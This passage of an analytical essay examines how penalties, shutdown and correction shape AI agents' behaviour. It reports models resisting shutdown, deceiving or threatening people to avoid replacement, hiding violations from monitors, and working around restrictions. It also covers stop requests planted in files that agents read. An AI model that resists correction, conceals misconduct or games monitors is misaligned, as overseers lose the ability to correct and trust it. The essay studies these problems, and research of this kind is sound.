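Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 works badly because it increases the benefit of hiding. The hidden violation now yields nothing and the open one yields −35, so the benefit of hiding rises from 15 to 35, and training pushes the model harder towards better concealment. If the model can cut detection to 1% by giving up another 1, the violation yields 7.1 even at the heavier penalty. Lemley and Casey cite a similar warning about people from the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who noted that high sanctions may lead to "greater efforts to avoid detection". Improving the monitor is safer. At the original penalty of 40, hiding a violation yields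 a loss once the monitor catches more than 22.5% of hidden violations.

Experiments on language models have found that penalties for visible misconduct can teach a model to hide it and carry on.

Choosing among candidates can have the same effect without any learning. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave only when they don't detect a test. The developer tests them all and discards the 15. The share of bad candidates falls from 20% to about 6%, but repeating the test would not catch any of the 5 that remain.

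### Robots that do not learn from interruptions

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce it, mostly with accidents rather than sanctions in mind. The proposals differ in how the system would regard being shut down, which matters if a court wants to use shutdown as a penalty.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* starts with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because that work is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. Nobody means to penalise it for going out, but like Lemley and Casey's drone, it learns from the shutdowns because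 it treats them as part of the job.

A safely interruptible robot would learn to do its job as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people had done so before. Orseau and Armstrong get there in two steps. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, which its operators force on it, so that it does not look like a feature of the warehouse. They then examine how the robot updates its estimate of what an action is worth. Two standard algorithms do this differently:

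- Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next.
- Sarsa adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the action the robot actually takes next.

When operators force a robot to stop, Q-learning ignores the forced action and updates its value estimates using the best available action. Sarsa uses the forced action, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

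The proofs for these algorithms assume a limited number of situations, each reachable from every other, which the robot keeps exploring forever. Operators cannot interrupt it every time at first, because it would not explore enough, but the chance of interruption can rise towards 100%. The result holds only in the long run and assumes that the designers wrote a correct reward function. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safe. This is the biggest limitation today, because developers mostly use these methods for reinforcement learning on language models.

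If the approach works, shutdown does not work as a penalty for the robot, because a robot that learns as if interruptions never happen cannot learn to avoid what led to one. The court can still stop the robot, and the owner still loses the income from it.

### Robots that treat the switch as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to accept shutdown. Its goal is to achieve whatever its human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

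Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 60% × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

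The argument depends on both the human's judgment and the robot's doubt. If the robot is certain that its action is worth 10, and the human wrongly presses the switch 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5 and the robot should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be certain and wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. Designers would have to find a level of doubt between these extremes.

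The premises are also demanding. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists them: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A trading agent whose only objective is profit does not meet the first premise.

Punitive shutdowns would undermine this design. The robot accepts the switch because a press means the action it just proposed is bad. If a court shuts it down for something it did last year, the press carries no information about the present action. Suppose the robot in the example expects a punitive shutdown with probability q, whatever it proposes. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 6, and once q exceeds two-thirds, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Courts would rarely punish that often, but every shutdown unrelated to the robot's current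 conduct slightly weakens its reason to defer.

### Robots that do not mind how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad describes a theorem Thornley published in 2024 that explains why this is difficult. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, while an agent that prefers what follows a press will press the button itself.

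The theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are standard in decision theory, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, or that it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad challenges that assumption with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request changes the situation by giving the agent reason to think that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes will also care about defying them. Thorstad concludes that the theorem does not show that catastrophic AI systems would resist an urgent order to stop. This is a good objection if developers can give agents that kind of concern, but a much weaker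 one otherwise.

Thornley's own solution is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter courses of events. Such an agent would prefer earning £20 in an hour to earning £10, but would not prefer a long run to a short one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 in small computer games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their training method gives less reward for game lengths the agent has already chosen often, so the agent learns to pick lengths at random while collecting coins efficiently within each. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and efficiency.

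Thorstad's main objection is that the agent performs worse, a loss he calls a safety tax. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers ten. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects ten, while one that chooses between the lengths at random averages 5.5. The gap grows with the number of coins in the long game. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the agent only with the best play for the same length, and they acknowledge that this is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist.

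A court could not deter Thornley's agent by threatening to shut it down, because the agent would not regard being shut down early as a loss. For the same reason, the agent would have no motive to hide a violation to keep running. The court could still deter the agent's owner.

### How current models respond to shutdown

Some models have acted in tests to avoid being replaced or modified, including by deceiving or threatening people. Thorstad thinks such tests show less than people suppose. In a study that followed one on o3 alone, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. O3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that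 three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to comply. The models also stopped when told the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that much of the resistance was a misunderstanding about which instruction took priority.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Thornley co-wrote, tested how seven newer models responded to a request to stop, inserted into recordings of agents doing programming and other computer work. The wording and timing of the request varied across 63,000 tests. In the main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set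 of command-line tasks.

On Terminal-Bench 2, Biyani and colleagues also tested requests without any signature system and requests planted in files or data that the agent read while working. The correct response to the planted requests was to ignore them.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
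| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it also ignored all except one of the planted ones. A model that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy for a stranger to sabotage, so a court order sent to an agent as a message needs to be in a form the agent can verify. The operator would normally cut off the computing power, and a refusal matters only if the agent can interfere with that.

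In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. When Kimi was asked to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In many of the other explanations, the models also gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason, and they usually carried on without refusing to stop. These explanations may not match the real cause, but they give little sign that the models feared punishment. The study did not present the shutdown as a penalty, so it cannot show whether doing so would have made resistance more common.

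According to DeBardeleben, Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but in October it disclosed cases of Claude working around restrictions.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

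Anthropic gave several reasons. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Some users value a particular model and lose something when it is retired. Researchers can learn from old models. The company also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

The safety reason for the commitment is the opposite of deterrence. If retirement is not final, a model has less to gain by resisting it, but the threat of retirement also has less force. Anthropic has in effect given up some power to threaten its models in return for a smaller risk that they will resist, which looks sensible given how little evidence there is that such threats improve behaviour. A court order to delete a released model would force Anthropic to break the commitment, but an order to store the only copy securely would not.

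None of this can influence a model that does not know about the commitment or does not believe it. Models learn about their own treatment largely from text.

### What models learn from text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such text in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

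Reports of sanctions could therefore affect later models, though it is hard to say in which direction. A judgment might describe how an agent threatened debtors and how the firm then corrected it, while a newspaper might present the same case as a machine fighting for its life, and a model might imitate the machine's resistance. The experiment did not examine legal sanctions, and it used documents written for the purpose, in far larger quantities than one court case would produce. A single judgment probably has no measurable effect, but thousands of articles about AI systems "executed" for their crimes might have one.

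Developers can filter or rewrite some of this material. Courts could help with very little effort by describing what the company did and what the engineers changed, without using the language of guilt and death.

### Penalties, disclosure and routine correction

A developer who wants a sanction to improve a model's conduct can penalise bad outcomes, reward the model for disclosing them, or make correction so routine that it carries no penalty.

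Penalising an outcome works best when it cannot be hidden. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which agents running competing platforms used Q-learning to set prices. Without intervention, the agents reliably learned to keep prices high together, although nobody had told them to collude. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalise an agent whenever its platform's price rose above market averages. Collusion fell sharply as they increased the penalty, and almost disappeared when the penalty was high.

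This is good evidence that a penalty can change what a learning system does. The simulation recorded every price, so the agents had no inspector to deceive and the concealment problem did not arise. A regulator in a real market would see the prices but not always the costs behind them, and might penalise an honest firm whose costs had risen. Idowu and colleagues add that heavy sanctions could make agents too cautious to cooperate when cooperation is useful.

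Where violations are easy to hide, rewarding disclosure looks better. Competition authorities already waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in a European case decided in 2016. Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, where the first to report would get the largest benefit and later ones would get less. They also suggest adding agents whose only job is to report the others. The scheme relies on each agent pursuing its own reward, so copies of one model that share a goal might gain nothing by reporting each other.

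Leniency also cannot make up for a weak monitor. In the earlier example, hiding a violation yields 5. Confessing would have to yield more than that to be more attractive, but then an agent would do better by breaking the rule and confessing than by obeying it, which yields 0. If the monitor instead catches 30% of hidden violations, hiding yields 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. With a penalty of 11 after a confession, confessing yields −1. Complying is then best, confessing second and hiding worst, as it should be. This order matters most when an agent must decide what to do after discovering that it has broken a rule by mistake.

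A developer can remove a model's reason to hide by pausing, inspecting and retraining it on a schedule, whether or not it has done anything wrong, and by designing the training so that it loses no reward when interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a different solution from sudden ones, because the agent should also put its work in order beforehand. The reason given for stopping may also help. In a study by Biyani and colleagues, models were least likely to carry on when they were told that the team had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish.

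The drawback of this approach is that correction no longer deters the model or condemns what it did, so sanctions on people must do both. In the debt collector's case, the agent could stop for inspection at 2 a.m. every day, even after a day without complaints, and the firm would pay the fine for the threats.
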